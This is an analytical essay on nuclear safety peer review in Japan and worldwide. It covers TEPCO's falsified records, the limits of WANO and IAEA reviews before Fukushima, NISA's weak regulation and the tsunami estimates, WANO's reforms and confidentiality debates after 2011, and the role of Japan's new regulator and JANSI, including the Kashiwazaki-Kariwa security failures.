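The IAEA's 2015 technical study, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, attributes the 2002 discovery of TEPCO's falsifications to allegations by employees. It counts this as a success for a reporting system that Japan introduced after a 1999 accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers. It also treats the repeated falsifications as a sign that NISA's inspections were not working well. It mentions no peer review that caught any of them.

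Before the scandal, the IAEA had visited only one TEPCO plant, Fukushima Daini, in 1992. The earliest concealment that TEPCO lists there dates from 1993, so the reviewers had no chance of finding it. Two later reviews had a better chance of finding concealment, but neither is publicly known to have done so. The IAEA reviewed Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in 2004, two years before the disclosure about seawater temperatures. The industry's own review body visited Fukushima Daiichi in January 2006, more than a year before TEPCO published the results of its second search.

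The reviewers don't deserve much blame for this. After the 2002 scandal, TEPCO had about 14,800 people search ten years of its own maintenance records over five months, and even they missed what came out later. A visiting team has only about three weeks. Foreign reviewers had one advantage at TEPCO, because the English reports often mentioned the cracks, but they would have needed a reason to ask for those reports and compare the two versions.

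More leverage would not have helped with any of this. A reviewer can press a company only about problems the reviewer has found, and at TEPCO, as at Peach Bottom, insiders knew about the misconduct long before any outsider did. The power to stop reactors even gave TEPCO's staff a motive to hide cracks, because each honest report could lead to months of lost electricity generation.

### Twelve reviews

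TEPCO's 2013 plan counts the outside reviews that the company had received before the accident, leaving out follow-up visits.

| Site | IAEA | WANO | JANTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fukushima Daini | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Head office | – | 1 | – |

The Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI) was the Japanese industry's own review body. It was founded in 2005 and took over the work of a network that 36 companies had formed after the Tokaimura accident.

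Fukushima Daiichi had two full WANO reviews in the nineteen years between WANO's first reviews and the accident. At INPO's pace of one every two years, it would have had about nine.

According to TEPCO's notice *日本原子力技術協会によるフォローアップレビューについて* (2007), JANTI followed up its January 2006 visit to Fukushima Daiichi with a second visit from 22 to 25 May 2007 and would post the results on its website. JANTI was therefore less secretive than WANO, since the dates and texts of WANO's six reviews do not appear to be public.

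The only known account of what the outside reviews found is one sentence in the 2013 plan. TEPCO wrote that the reviews had identified a number of improvements to make, mainly in operations, maintenance and radiation control, and that it had acted on each one. WANO's teams normally covered these areas, and the IAEA's reviews had a similar focus. TEPCO's *東京電力 柏崎刈羽原子力発電所 IAEA OSART受審の概要* (2006), a set of slides on the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa visit, lists nine areas. They include training, chemistry and emergency planning, but not whether the plant's design could withstand an earthquake or a flood.

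On paper, then, TEPCO did what its reviewers asked, but according to the same plan, this meant little. When a finding concerned radiation control, only the radiation staff dealt with it, and nobody looked for a deeper cause or for the same problem in other departments. Because follow-up inspections disrupted normal work, employees seemed to concentrate on "not getting any indicated items to deal with in the first place". If they got one anyway, they found some way to dispose of it neatly.

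TEPCO wrote this in tentative language, at a time when its policy was to express contrition. It is still an admission against the company's interest, and it is consistent with what Wahlström and colleagues had noticed in 2003 about recurring findings.

TEPCO believed that the government's response to the 2002 scandal had made matters worse. The law now required a formal quality management system, and NISA checked it four times a year, mainly by going through manuals and records. TEPCO wrote thick manuals, handled all deviations, even trivial ones, by the same procedure, and came to feel that satisfying the inspector was enough. Its nuclear division was always undergoing some review or audit. Companies have obvious reasons to complain about paperwork, but this complaint is plausible, because a company under pressure to close a regulator's findings may get better at closing them without getting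 any safer.

### What Asmolov said

The claim that Japan ignored WANO's warnings comes from Vladimir Asmolov, then WANO's president and a senior executive of the Russian nuclear operator Rosenergoatom. He made it in Vienna in August 2012, at a meeting of the countries that belong to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The trade newsletter Nucleonics Week reported it on 30 August, and a blog post, *Pressure and Containment* (2012), reproduces the article.

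The newsletter paraphrased Asmolov's main statement, which was that several IAEA and WANO missions had identified the weaknesses in the Japanese system over the years but the Japanese had not acted. His three examples were the regulator's position inside the industry ministry, its lack of technical competence, and TEPCO's failure to make important safety improvements to its plants after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl.

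WANO reviews operators, so the first two criticisms probably came instead from an IAEA mission that examined NISA itself in 2007. It reported that NISA's inspectors could enter plants only at certain times and that the division of work between NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission, a government advisory body, was unclear. It also noted that Japan had no binding requirements for accidents worse than those the plants were designed for, and suggested that NISA keep working on a systematic approach to them. The IAEA later concluded that this suggestion did not seem to have led to further efforts.

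This is the best-documented case of international reviewers raising an issue that mattered in 2011, without effect. However, they were reviewing a government agency, and they raised the issue gently. The IAEA's *Historical Development of the Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Nuclear Safety* records that the same mission also praised Japan for updating its nuclear laws.

Of Asmolov's examples, only the third could have come from WANO. He named no report, plant or year, and he was speaking of the two organisations together. As WANO's president he could presumably have seen the confidential reports, which makes his statement more credible. But he also had reason to prefer an account in which the reviewers had been right, and Russia was using the meeting to argue for a new high-level group on the international safety system. WANO may have warned TEPCO about the design of its plants,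 but Asmolov's statement can't establish what any warning said.

### How much power NISA had

NISA began work in January 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which was also responsible for promoting nuclear energy. NISA depended on other parts of the government for its budget and staff. Its policy officials moved between departments of the ministry and often knew little about reactors. Its technical experts came from the industry, and they too had to change jobs every two or three years.

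*The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) gives the harshest account of the agency. Japan's parliament set up the commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and used its legal powers to get documents that NISA had withheld. It described the relationship between NISA and the operators as "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry had come to control its regulator. For example, NISA told the operators that they need not plan for a long loss of all electrical power, and then asked them to write the justification. The operators' lobby group, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, got new rules weakened or delayed, partly because stricter rules might help people who were suing to close plants.

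The government's investigation committee, whose findings the IAEA drew on, also criticised NISA for weak enforcement and a lack of urgency. It said NISA was also motivated by a worry that new safety requirements would alarm the public by implying that existing plants were not safe enough.

All of this is evidence that Japan's regulator was weak. But NISA had stopped Unit 1 for a year in 2002, and the law allowed the government to suspend or revoke a licence and provided for fines and prison sentences. Why didn't NISA use these powers to get TEPCO to protect its plants?

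Part of the answer is legal. NISA could punish an operator for breaking a rule, and cheating in an official test was plainly a breach. But it had no legal basis for ordering an operator to bring an old plant up to a new standard on matters already settled in the plant's permit. When standards changed, NISA asked operators to check their plants against the new ones voluntarily. According to the IAEA's final report on the accident, as quoted in The Japan Times (2015), it was unclear which Japanese bodies could issue binding safety instructions without delay. The NRC was in a much stronger position at Peach Bottom, where it had closed the plant on a broad judgment about safety.

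The law is only part of the explanation. In 2006 Japan issued a new guideline on earthquakes, and NISA asked operators to assess their reactors against it by June 2009. TEPCO submitted limited interim reports and decided on its own to move the deadline to January 2016. According to the National Diet of Japan's commission, NISA knew the work was late and the plant needed strengthening, but it let the delay pass. At the time of the earthquake, TEPCO had added none of the required reinforcements to Units 1 to 3. NISA could at least have told the public about this. Instead, in February 2011, it approved another ten years of operation for Unit 1, the oldest reactor at the site.

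TEPCO therefore faced effective enforcement against fraud once someone had exposed it. But NISA had doubtful powers to require that an old plant be able to survive a rare disaster, and it showed little wish to test those powers.

### The tsunami estimates

The original permit for Fukushima Daiichi assumed that no tsunami would be higher than 3.1 metres. TEPCO raised its own estimate to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009, and raised the seawater pumps each time. The IAEA mentions these steps as a caution against hindsight, since they show that the company had taken some action on tsunami risk.

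By 2006, however, TEPCO and NISA both knew that a wave reaching the level of the main buildings could cut off all power, and that a smaller one could disable the seawater pumps and lead to core damage. In 2008 TEPCO obtained two higher estimates of tsunami height, one of more than 15 metres based on work by a government earthquake research body, and one of about 9 metres based on a study of a tsunami in 869. The pumps stood about 4 metres above sea level and the main buildings about 10, so the smaller wave would threaten the pumps and the larger one the entire plant. In March 2011 the water rose to about 14 metres.

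TEPCO took no protective measures in response to either estimate. It asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to judge whether the higher one was valid, and the society was still considering this when the tsunami came. It set the lower one aside because the scientists had not settled on a model of the ancient earthquake. In 2009 and 2010 it commissioned drilling along the coast to look for traces of the tsunami that earthquake had caused.

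Each of these decisions had a scientific excuse. The commission objected that sound risk management does not wait for scientific certainty when the possible loss is so great. It also found that the electric power companies had been improperly involved in drawing up the society's method for estimating tsunamis, which NISA had accepted without checking. In its 2013 plan, TEPCO admitted a further motive, much like the one that had led staff to hide the cracks. People at the company believed that if they announced a new risk, regulators and local communities would demand excessive protection and the reactors might face a long shutdown.

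Another operator under the same weak regulator avoided this outcome. Tohoku Electric Power Company's Onagawa plant was further north on the same coast, closer to the earthquake's epicentre, and had newer reactors of the same general type. The tsunami hit Onagawa too, but the plant shut down safely. An article on PreventionWeb credits Tohoku's habit of studying earthquakes and tsunamis elsewhere and improving its defences. One comparison can't separate the effect of a company's culture from that of its site or the age of its reactors, but NISA did not stop an operator from doing better than the rules required.

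### Leverage and scope

A review can fail for lack of leverage, when the company does not act on what the reviewers tell it, or for lack of scope, when the reviewers never examine the thing that goes wrong. For Fukushima, the evidence for a failure of scope is better, although accounts that cite Asmolov tend to assume a failure of leverage. Before the accident, WANO's reviews concentrated on how people ran and maintained a plant. They largely left out its design and its ability to survive a severe accident, which WANO added only afterwards. There is no public evidence that a WANO team ever asked TEPCO how high a wave Fukushima Daiichi could withstand.

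Even if WANO had been able to force TEPCO to act fully on every finding about operations, maintenance and radiation control, the emergency generators and switchgear would still have been in places that the water reached. Better operation might have reduced the damage. According to the Diet's commission, TEPCO had no manual or training for running Unit 1's backup cooling system in such an emergency, and diagrams were missing from the instructions for severe accidents. The commission thought that better preparation would have made a more effective response possible. But it also concluded that the workers, with the training and equipment they had, could not have changed the course of events once all power was gone.

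The tsunami also damaged Fukushima Daini, where about 200 workers laid most of nine kilometres of temporary cable in a day to restore cooling, and all four reactors shut down safely. TEPCO says Daini fared better than Daiichi mainly because one outside power line survived there, and believes the result would have been the same if the two plants had swapped staff. The company has an interest in defending its Daiichi staff, but the surviving power line was a very large advantage. Even if TEPCO had fully acted on the kind of findings WANO is known to have made, the accident would probably still have happened.

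Even if WANO had covered design and had told TEPCO in 2008 that a large tsunami would destroy the plant's power supply, TEPCO could have replied that the science was unsettled and that it was studying the matter. The company had responded to much the same warning from its own engineers by sending it for further study. An outside team would have had the advantage of presenting the finding to the chief executive in person, but WANO's procedure had no step beyond that. Passing the report to NISA would have achieved little, because NISA had known about the danger since 2006. WANO's board might have gone to other governments, as it did over Chernobyl, but it would have had to be very sure of an estimate that was disputed.

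The scope of WANO's reviews therefore explains why it apparently gave no warning. A warning would probably have failed anyway, because WANO lacked leverage over TEPCO. Unlike the failure of scope, which probably did happen, the failure of leverage is a prediction about how TEPCO would have behaved. It is a fairly safe prediction, given how the company treated its own engineers' estimates and NISA's 2009 deadline.

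WANO's single review of TEPCO's head office could change this assessment. The Diet's commission found that severe accidents were never on the list of risks that senior management discussed, because TEPCO regarded nuclear safety as a matter for the plants. A corporate peer review examines a company's head office rather than a plant, so the reviewers ought to notice such a gap. If WANO's team recorded it and the executives did nothing, Asmolov was right on the point that matters most here. If the team missed it, WANO's reviews were too narrow even at the level where TEPCO made its decisions about tsunamis. Neither WANO nor TEPCO appears to have published the report.

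The accident is also weaker evidence than it seems that INPO is more effective than WANO. After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large parts of a site to fire or explosion, which included having ways to keep the fuel cool. The Diet's commission thought that the same measures might have prevented the accident if NISA had passed them on and TEPCO had adopted them. INPO did not have to persuade American plants to adopt them, because they were mandatory.

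## What WANO changed after Fukushima and what it left alone

On 30 March 2011, less than three weeks after the earthquake, WANO's governing board decided to set up a commission to work out how WANO needed to change. The Post-Fukushima Commission had fourteen members under Tom Mitchell, then chief executive of Ontario Power Generation in Canada. Asmolov was a member, and the Japanese operator Kansai Electric and JANTI each supplied one. All fourteen came from the nuclear industry, and none represented a regulator or an insurer, although INPO drew much of its leverage from regulators and insurers.

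WANO already had trouble getting members to do what it asked. Felgate (2011), then its managing director, reported in his August talk *Post-Fukushima WANO* that 21 stations had missed the goal of a review every six years, with gaps of up to 10 to 13 years. WANO wanted at least one mishap report per reactor each year but never received any from about 30 reactors. Reviewers kept finding the same weaknesses, and the gap between the best and worst quarters of the industry had not closed. Felgate expected the commission to propose "greater member accountability to member obligations".

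Members could respond quickly when they were frightened. On 17 March WANO told operators to check whether their plants could withstand floods, fires and a total loss of power. By August it had replies covering every commercial reactor except those at Fukushima Daiichi and Daini. The most common weakness, with 218 instances, was equipment that a plant would need in an earthquake but did not meet earthquake standards. Operators were thus willing to admit serious problems to WANO without being legally required to, though regulators were asking similar questions that year and the answers stayed confidential.

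Members unanimously approved the commission's recommendations at the general meeting in Shenzhen, China, in October 2011. According to World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO*, WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but conceded that it had exposed gaps in what WANO covered. The recommendations became twelve projects, and Asmolov chaired the committee that oversaw them. WANO closed ten of the projects in 2015, and Prozesky's *Safety seven years on* (2018) reported that it had carried out all twelve.

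The vote may have been unanimous because the accident had changed every operator's mind, or because the package contained nothing a reluctant operator would refuse.

### More frequent reviews and compulsory grades

WANO now reviews each station every four years, with a follow-up two years after each review. It therefore visits about as often as INPO does, although a follow-up covers less than a full review. WANO also got better at keeping to its timetable. Soon after becoming chief executive in 2016, Peter Prozesky told Nuclear Engineering International that WANO had reviewed every station within the required time. With shorter gaps between visits, a manager who postpones a repair is more likely to still be in the job when the reviewers return.

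WANO needed many more people for this. It had 170 staff in 2011 and expected to have nearly 400 by 2014, Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2013. Some were permanent and others were on two-year loans from operators. Jacques Regaldo, a former executive of the French utility EDF who had just become WANO's chairman, said the Paris centre now had two people who had been vice-presidents in charge of plants. A station manager may find it harder to dismiss criticism from someone who has done the same job. Otherwise, the extra staff mainly let WANO carry out more reviews.

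The commission also made corporate peer reviews compulsory. Every member had one by 2018, and each must have another every six years. The reviewers look at how head office governs and monitors its plants, manages its staff and communicates. This addressed a weakness, since Peach Bottom and TEPCO both had problems at headquarters. But the chief executive may be the cause of a problem the reviewers find. INPO went to the company's directors over Peach Bottom, whereas WANO's published accounts of corporate reviews do not mention going to directors.

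Compulsory grading was a larger break with WANO's past. Since 1 September 2014, every member with a power reactor has had to accept an overall assessment that used to be optional, according to WANO (2015). Grades run from 1 (best) to 5, as at INPO. The grade compares a plant's safety with that of the industry worldwide, and WANO gives it to the chief executive in confidence (Nuclear Plant Journal, 2018). Prozesky called it "a hard measure of performance".

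Managers can dispute a long list of findings one by one, but a single number is harder to explain away. Even so, Peach Bottom's executives resisted for two years after INPO gave the plant a 5. INPO's grades later affected insurance premiums as well. WANO copied the grading scale but did not link it to premiums.

### What members must do

Members' duties also became more explicit. Laurent Stricker, another former EDF executive and WANO's chairman at the time, listed fifteen of them in a lecture at Oxford, *Lessons learned WANO action to improve Nuclear Safety* (2012). A member must host plant and corporate reviews, send its chief executive to the exit meetings, report complete and accurate performance data, and supply people to WANO. It must also "accept inputs from WANO and other Member CEOs" about the need to improve.

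That last duty gives other chief executives some standing to intervene. An executive who calls a struggling company in another country can point out that it agreed to hear such criticism. But a duty to accept advice is weak, and none of the fifteen duties explicitly requires a member to correct the areas for improvement that reviewers find at its own plant. The closest is a duty to apply lessons from events elsewhere, such as the recommendations in WANO's special reports on the most important events.

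Members did start to meet at least one of their obligations, which was to report mishaps. In 2013 Regaldo said that there were no longer any "silent units", down from about 30 two years earlier. This is good evidence that WANO can change members' behaviour without government backing. But reporting a mishap is a small burden on an operator, and WANO keeps the report confidential. An operator has much more reason to resist a repair that takes a reactor out of service for months.

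WANO also agreed to recognise reviews by other organisations as equivalent to its own if they met its standards. Prozesky wrote that INPO's reviews had qualified since February 2016 and that WANO was still studying others. The candidates included the IAEA and the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI), which replaced JANTI after the accident. WANO still describes this work as under way. Recognition spares a plant a second, similar inspection, but it adds no pressure where INPO does not operate. It could reduce the pressure if WANO accepted reviews by a lenient national body.

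### A wider subject for the reviews

Several of the twelve projects expanded what reviewers examine. Since April 2013, reviewers have assessed whether a plant and its parent company are ready for an emergency. They also check the people, equipment and instructions that a plant would need in a severe accident, and whether it can keep its used fuel cool.

The commission had more difficulty with design. In 2013 WANO said it had to be "very thoughtful and selective" about which parts of a plant's design to evaluate, and it settled on a limited role. Reviewers read up on the design and check that the plant properly manages the features its safety depends on, but they do not judge the design itself or recommend changes to it.

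Prozesky said only that WANO would have "a better chance now" of catching the danger at Fukushima Daiichi, which seems fair. A review team might ask what TEPCO had done with its new tsunami estimates, or whether operators had practised running Unit 1's backup cooling without power. But the team would not recommend a sea wall, and the wider scope would give WANO no new way to make TEPCO act.

### The argument over confidentiality

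In April 2011, a month after the accident, Stricker suggested a change that would have increased WANO's leverage. He told Nature, in an interview summarised in Physics Today's *Nuclear safety chief calls for reform* (2011), that WANO should no longer owe confidentiality to operators that failed to make progress on their areas for improvement. Those operators would then risk exposure to investors, neighbours and regulators.

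The five recommendations that members approved in October did not include the proposal. One of the twelve projects was titled "Visibility and Transparency", but WANO used both words narrowly. Visibility meant promoting WANO to the outside world, and transparency meant sharing information among members.

Asmolov, then WANO's president, went further than Stricker and said at a Russian industry conference in June 2012 that WANO should publish its peer reviews. Regaldo rejected the idea the following year. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public", he told Nuclear Engineering International. Prozesky recalled in a 2017 interview with World Nuclear News, *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, that WANO's governors had debated publication at length after the accident. They concluded that WANO could explain why and how it worked but not what it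 found. Each member has signed a confidentiality agreement with WANO, and an outsider with a legitimate reason to see a report must sign one too.

Regaldo's point is serious. Marshall had made it in WANO's early days, and Wahlström and colleagues had supported it. Prozesky added that confidentiality let WANO be "far more aggressive and forthright" with weak plants.

But this argument applies mainly to Asmolov's proposal to publish everything. Under Stricker's proposal, WANO could have announced that a company had failed to fix a problem without repeating anything its staff had said. Some employees would still have held back, because they could not know in advance whether their company would fix the problem. But the effect would presumably have been smaller than under Asmolov's proposal, and WANO could have tried Stricker's on a few cases.

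INPO's experience also suggests that a reviewer can share some information and still get honest answers. By 2010 it was letting NEIL see plants' ratings and alerting the NRC to serious problems, and it still found enough wrong to give some plants poor grades. Because this information went to an insurer and a regulator rather than the public, INPO's example supports disclosure to bodies that can act on the information more than it supports publication.

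Confidentiality also doesn't guarantee candour. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its AC power for twelve minutes, and the station manager hid this from both the regulator and his own head office, as Felgate told students at Oxford in *Post-Fukushima WANO* (2012). A promise to keep a review out of the press would do little to reassure a manager who evidently wanted to keep people in his own company and the government from finding out.

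Prozesky also defended secrecy by telling Nuclear Engineering International that WANO's reports describe how far a plant falls short of excellence, while national regulators make sure that it meets minimum standards. The public therefore does not need WANO's findings to know that a plant is safe enough. This argument holds only where the regulator does its job. NISA had not made TEPCO finish its overdue earthquake work, so people living near Fukushima Daiichi could not rely on the regulator for that assurance. Confidentiality is hardest to justify in countries with weak regulators, where WANO's findings may be the only independent warning.

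Secrecy also makes it hard to find out whether WANO's reviews work. Zhou, Luo and Lee (2026) note in *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* that researchers have struggled to connect WANO's activities to safety results because so few review findings are public. When WANO had its own offices reviewed in 2012, Regaldo declined to share those results too.

WANO did become more open in one way. A September 2012 agreement lets it exchange information with the IAEA, which, like WANO, cannot order a plant to do anything. José Gago, who succeeded Mitchell as WANO's chairman in 2025, said in World Nuclear News' article *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows* that he did not foresee a higher public profile for WANO, though he was sure members would debate the question again.

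### Whether the sanctions exist

Soon after the Shenzhen vote, an industry news digest reported that reviews would now take place every four years, with "sanctions to apply for non-compliance". Kearney (2011) reproduced the digest in a blog post, *WANO expands scope of activities*. The digest cited WANO and the trade news service Platts, so the mention of sanctions probably had some basis, and it fits Felgate's forecast of greater accountability.

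No public document appears to set out who would decide on a sanction, what warnings would come first or what the penalty would be. Sanctions do not appear in World Nuclear News's report on the same vote, Felgate's list of the twelve changes, Stricker's fifteen obligations or WANO's 2015 account of the projects. Regaldo (2014), in *WANO Actions to Reinforce the Operators' Safety Culture Worldwide*, called members' obligations "strict" and wrote that WANO "pressures its members" through its commitments and rules, but he did not say what would happen to a member that broke them.

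There is also no public record of WANO suspending or naming a member for ignoring a review. WANO's report on 2021 lists no expulsions among that year's membership changes (WANO, 2024). Taiwan Power Company withdrew its Chinshan plant because it was decommissioning the reactors, and two Russian firms that did not operate plants left at their own request. A single year proves little, and WANO may discipline members privately. A private reprimand could embarrass a chief executive in front of colleagues, but regulators and investors who never heard of it could not add to the pressure.

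Suspension would be a poor threat in any case. A suspended operator would lose WANO's reviews, training, expert help and reports on events at other plants. These are the things most likely to make its plants safer, and every other operator would share the risk. An operator that disliked being reviewed might not mind being suspended. An American utility that left INPO, by contrast, would put its insurance at risk.

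WANO's leaders have firmly opposed cutting anyone off. Stricker advised the students at Oxford to make sure that "no one is isolated". At its general meeting in Abu Dhabi in September, WANO (2024) resolved to ensure that "no member nuclear power station becomes isolated". The resolution concerned plants near the fighting in Ukraine and Russia, not members that ignore their reviews, but the same reasoning would count against suspending a badly run plant anywhere.

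The make-up of the governing board is a further obstacle to sanctions. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, the chief executive of the largest member in each region automatically has a seat. Any sanction put to the board would therefore need support from executives whose own companies could later face one, and the largest operators would help judge their own cases.

WANO's own example of a successful review comes from Kansai Electric's Ohi plant, where managers had put so much effort into meeting Japan's new safety rules that the plant's management of safety during shutdowns had deteriorated. A WANO team pointed this out in 2015, and the managers accepted the finding and made changes without any sanction. The case does not show how WANO would deal with managers who rejected its findings.

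### Continuous monitoring and the chief executives

WANO's biggest change since the twelve projects is that it no longer relies mainly on visits. Members had asked for more frequent feedback, and Mitchell agreed that "four years is a long time" (Dalton 2025, *Global Nuclear Safety Group WANO Rolls Out New Service*). By the end of 2025, more than 400 reactors were using a system called enhanced performance monitoring, in which WANO looks at about 60 indicators each quarter, including whether a plant's maintenance backlog is growing. WANO chose the indicators by searching more than 1,000 past review reports, with the help of machine learning, for signs that had preceded serious problems (World Nuclear News, *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*).

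WANO's experts meet to discuss each plant's results and put the plant in a category that determines how closely WANO will work with it. They then explain the results to the plant's executives. The plant receives what WANO's *Overview of services* calls "a graded level of support". A plant in decline can expect more advice and visits. Naoki Chigusa, WANO's chief executive, told Dalton (2026, *WANO Increases Ability To Monitor Nuclear Plant Performance And Predict Trends*) that members who recognise a decline ask for further help.

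Monitoring makes it harder for a plant to look good only when reviewers are there. It also lets WANO raise a problem with executives within months. However, the plants supply the data themselves. An indicator of maintenance backlogs would not have shown that Peach Bottom's operators were asleep, and TEPCO falsified records it gave to a regulator with legal powers. Monitoring may help most with honest companies that haven't noticed their performance is declining.

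INPO used this method earlier and helped WANO adopt it. Jeff Place, the INPO executive who deals with the industry, said in an interview (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*) that INPO sorts plants into four categories and that almost 70 percent were in the category that needs the least attention. INPO also had several people in WANO's London office running some of its programmes.

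Both bodies also bring chief executives together. After WANO's 2017 general meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, Prozesky said they had shared the industry's performance "in a very transparent way", which put pressure on those who needed to improve. In 2021, when the pandemic prevented a general meeting, WANO's chairman and chief executive met members' chief executives region by region. They discussed how far companies had carried out WANO's recommendations and what reviewers had found wrong with the companies' leadership. World Nuclear News' *WANO stresses importance of collaboration for nuclear growth* (2026) reported that performance trends were on the agenda again at a September 2026 meeting in Tokyo, which TEPCO helped host.

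These meetings are the closest WANO comes to INPO's private session for chief executives. The general meetings are closed, and public accounts do not show whether anyone names the plants with poor grades. They normally take place only every two years, and the one in Tokyo drew more than 400 people from 38 countries. An executive is likely to care less about the opinion of a stranger abroad than about that of a colleague in the same national industry. The regional meetings may work better, since fewer people attend and more of them know one another.

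WANO thus has its own versions of INPO's inspections, grades and monitoring, and a weaker version of its gatherings of chief executives. None of the twelve projects tied a plant's grade to its insurance or required WANO to warn a national regulator about a dangerous plant. So a company that can tolerate its peers' disapproval still risks much less by ignoring WANO than an American utility would by ignoring INPO. The difference remains even where the inspections are the same. Place said that INPO and WANO's Atlanta centre do exactly the same work at Koeberg in South Africa as at Byron in Illinois, but the NRC has authority only over Byron.

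## Japan after 2012, with a stronger regulator and a new industry body

In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies that had failed to change TEPCO's behaviour. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent regulator, took over from NISA, and in November the industry founded the Japan Nuclear Safety Institute (JANSI) to succeed JANTI. The operators and most of their plants remained. If peer review gets its leverage from a strong regulator, Japanese companies should have started taking their reviewers more seriously after these changes.

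The most direct evidence would be the share of reviewers' findings that companies acted on before and after 2012, but the reviews are largely confidential. Two scandals provide less direct evidence, because the public record shows who found each problem and who made the company act. TEPCO let security lapse at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, and Chubu Electric Power falsified earthquake data for its Hamaoka plant.

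### A regulator that could keep reactors shut

Within 14 months of the accident every reactor in Japan had stopped, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). To restart one, its owner had to show the NRA that the reactor met new, stricter rules. NISA had lacked clear power to impose new standards on old plants, but the NRA could keep a plant shut and earning nothing by withholding its approval.

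The NRA has used this power. In November 2024 it refused to approve the Tsuruga 2 reactor, nine years after the owner had applied, according to the industry association JAIF's *Current Status of Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2025). The new rules also applied to reactors that had already restarted. Units 1 and 2 at the Sendai plant were idle again in 2020 because they did not comply, according to Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*.

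The NRA's inspections took longer to improve. In 2016 it had about 150 inspectors, who received a two-week basic course, while American inspectors trained for two years. The Japanese inspectors spent an average of 168 hours a year at each plant, compared with 2,000 in the United States (Insurance Journal, 2016). An IAEA mission that January made recommendations about the inspection programme, and Kasagawa (2024), an NRA official, begins his account of the programme's evolution with these recommendations. A new inspection system came fully into operation in April 2020, according to the NRA.

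Japan had largely ignored an earlier IAEA review that found its inspections inadequate. The IAEA could not compel Japan to act in 2016 either, so the most likely reason Japan acted this time is that its young regulator wanted to prove itself. An outside review seems to have changed a Japanese institution without enforcement, though that institution was a regulator, not a company that sells electricity.

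CNIC, a Japanese anti-nuclear group, questions the NRA's independence because the agency takes staff on loan from organisations it regulates and assigns them to its licensing department. Even so, the NRA was much more willing than NISA to tell an operator no.

### What JANSI took from INPO

JANSI explained its design in an April 2013 presentation, when it had about 140 staff. It asked whether the industry had done enough before the accident to improve safety beyond what the rules required (Japan Nuclear Safety Institute, 2013). It did not mention JANTI, but it stressed that operators would have no influence over JANSI's technical evaluations, which only JANSI's chairman could approve. It added that safety improvement must not become a "self-centered, self-satisfied activity of the operator ...". JANSI's founders evidently thought that operators had previously had too much say in judging themselves.

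JANSI's reviews follow the same pattern as INPO's and WANO's. A team spends about two weeks at a plant, records areas for improvement, and presents its conclusions about two months later. A follow-up review comes after two years. Unlike WANO's original procedure, JANSI's also assigns each plant a senior representative, who visits between reviews to check progress and see where the plant needs help.

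The practice JANSI copied most directly from INPO was a meeting of all the operators' chief executives, held about four times a year. The chairman gives the executives recommendations in person, and they commit to improvements in front of one another. JANSI calls this "peer pressure" in a slide. INPO gathers its chief executives for this purpose only once a year, so the Japanese version appears stronger. But executives who meet that often may be reluctant to embarrass one another, especially when their companies have long lobbied together.

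JANSI also tried to correct the narrow scope of earlier reviews by making severe accidents its first priority. It planned to build a database of the protective measures in use in Japan and Western countries, identify where Japan was behind, and recommend what to add. Such a comparison before 2011 might have revealed the measures that American plants had adopted after the attacks of September 2001.

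The presentation does not mention grading plants, sharing results with insurers or reporting to the NRA. It was an early document, and JANSI may have added some of these later. They matter because INPO's leverage comes largely from arrangements like these. INPO's *Our Partners* lists the NRC and two nuclear insurers, including NEIL, alongside JANSI, which it credits with coordinating the self-regulation of Japan's industry. Under the design JANSI described in 2013, an executive who disregarded its advice would face uncomfortable quarterly meetings, but not a higher insurance premium or a call from the regulator.

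### The security failures at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa

TEPCO applied in September 2013 to restart Units 6 and 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. In December 2017 the NRA approved the changes to the reactors. According to JAIF, the NRA also examined whether TEPCO had the technical ability to run them, because the company had caused the Fukushima accident, and found no reason to conclude that it did not.

In September 2020 an employee entered the central control room at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa with a colleague's ID card. On 27 January 2021 TEPCO told the NRA that a contractor had accidentally damaged equipment for detecting intruders. In February it reported faults at 15 locations and said it had arranged substitute measures at the first 12. NRA inspectors visited the plant three times between 21 February and 4 March. They found that the substitutes had been ineffective at several locations since March 2020, so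 an intruder could have gone undetected for long periods. TEPCO said nobody had broken in. World Nuclear News' *Regulator bans fuel loading at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa* describes these events.

TEPCO disclosed the broken equipment itself, and the NRA found the more serious failure through its own inspection. Neither the disclosure nor the discovery was quick. Jiji Press reported that similar lapses may have occurred several times since at least January 2018, the month after the NRA had found no reason to doubt TEPCO's competence.

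The NRA rated the failures red, the worst of its four ratings. On 14 April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant or loading it into the reactors, which JAIF said made operation "essentially impossible". World Nuclear News put the value of restarting the two units at about 100 billion yen a year (about $916 million at the time).

### A regulator doing a peer reviewer's work

The NRA examined security at every Japanese nuclear utility to find out whether other plants had the same problem. Its staff inspected sites and records and interviewed employees. They concluded that the failures were specific to Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and not shared by the rest of TEPCO or by other companies. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *東京電力柏崎刈羽原子力発電所におけるIDカード不正使用事案及び核物質防護設備の機能の一部喪失事案に対する追加検査の中間とりまとめ* (2022) gives the details.

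The manager in charge of security at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa spent only about a fifth of his time on it and visited the security control centre roughly once a quarter. The detection equipment did not suit the local terrain and weather, so it produced many false alarms. Other plants had chosen equipment to fit their conditions. Some had also installed biometric checks where the rules did not require them, and the guards at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa had wanted such checks too.

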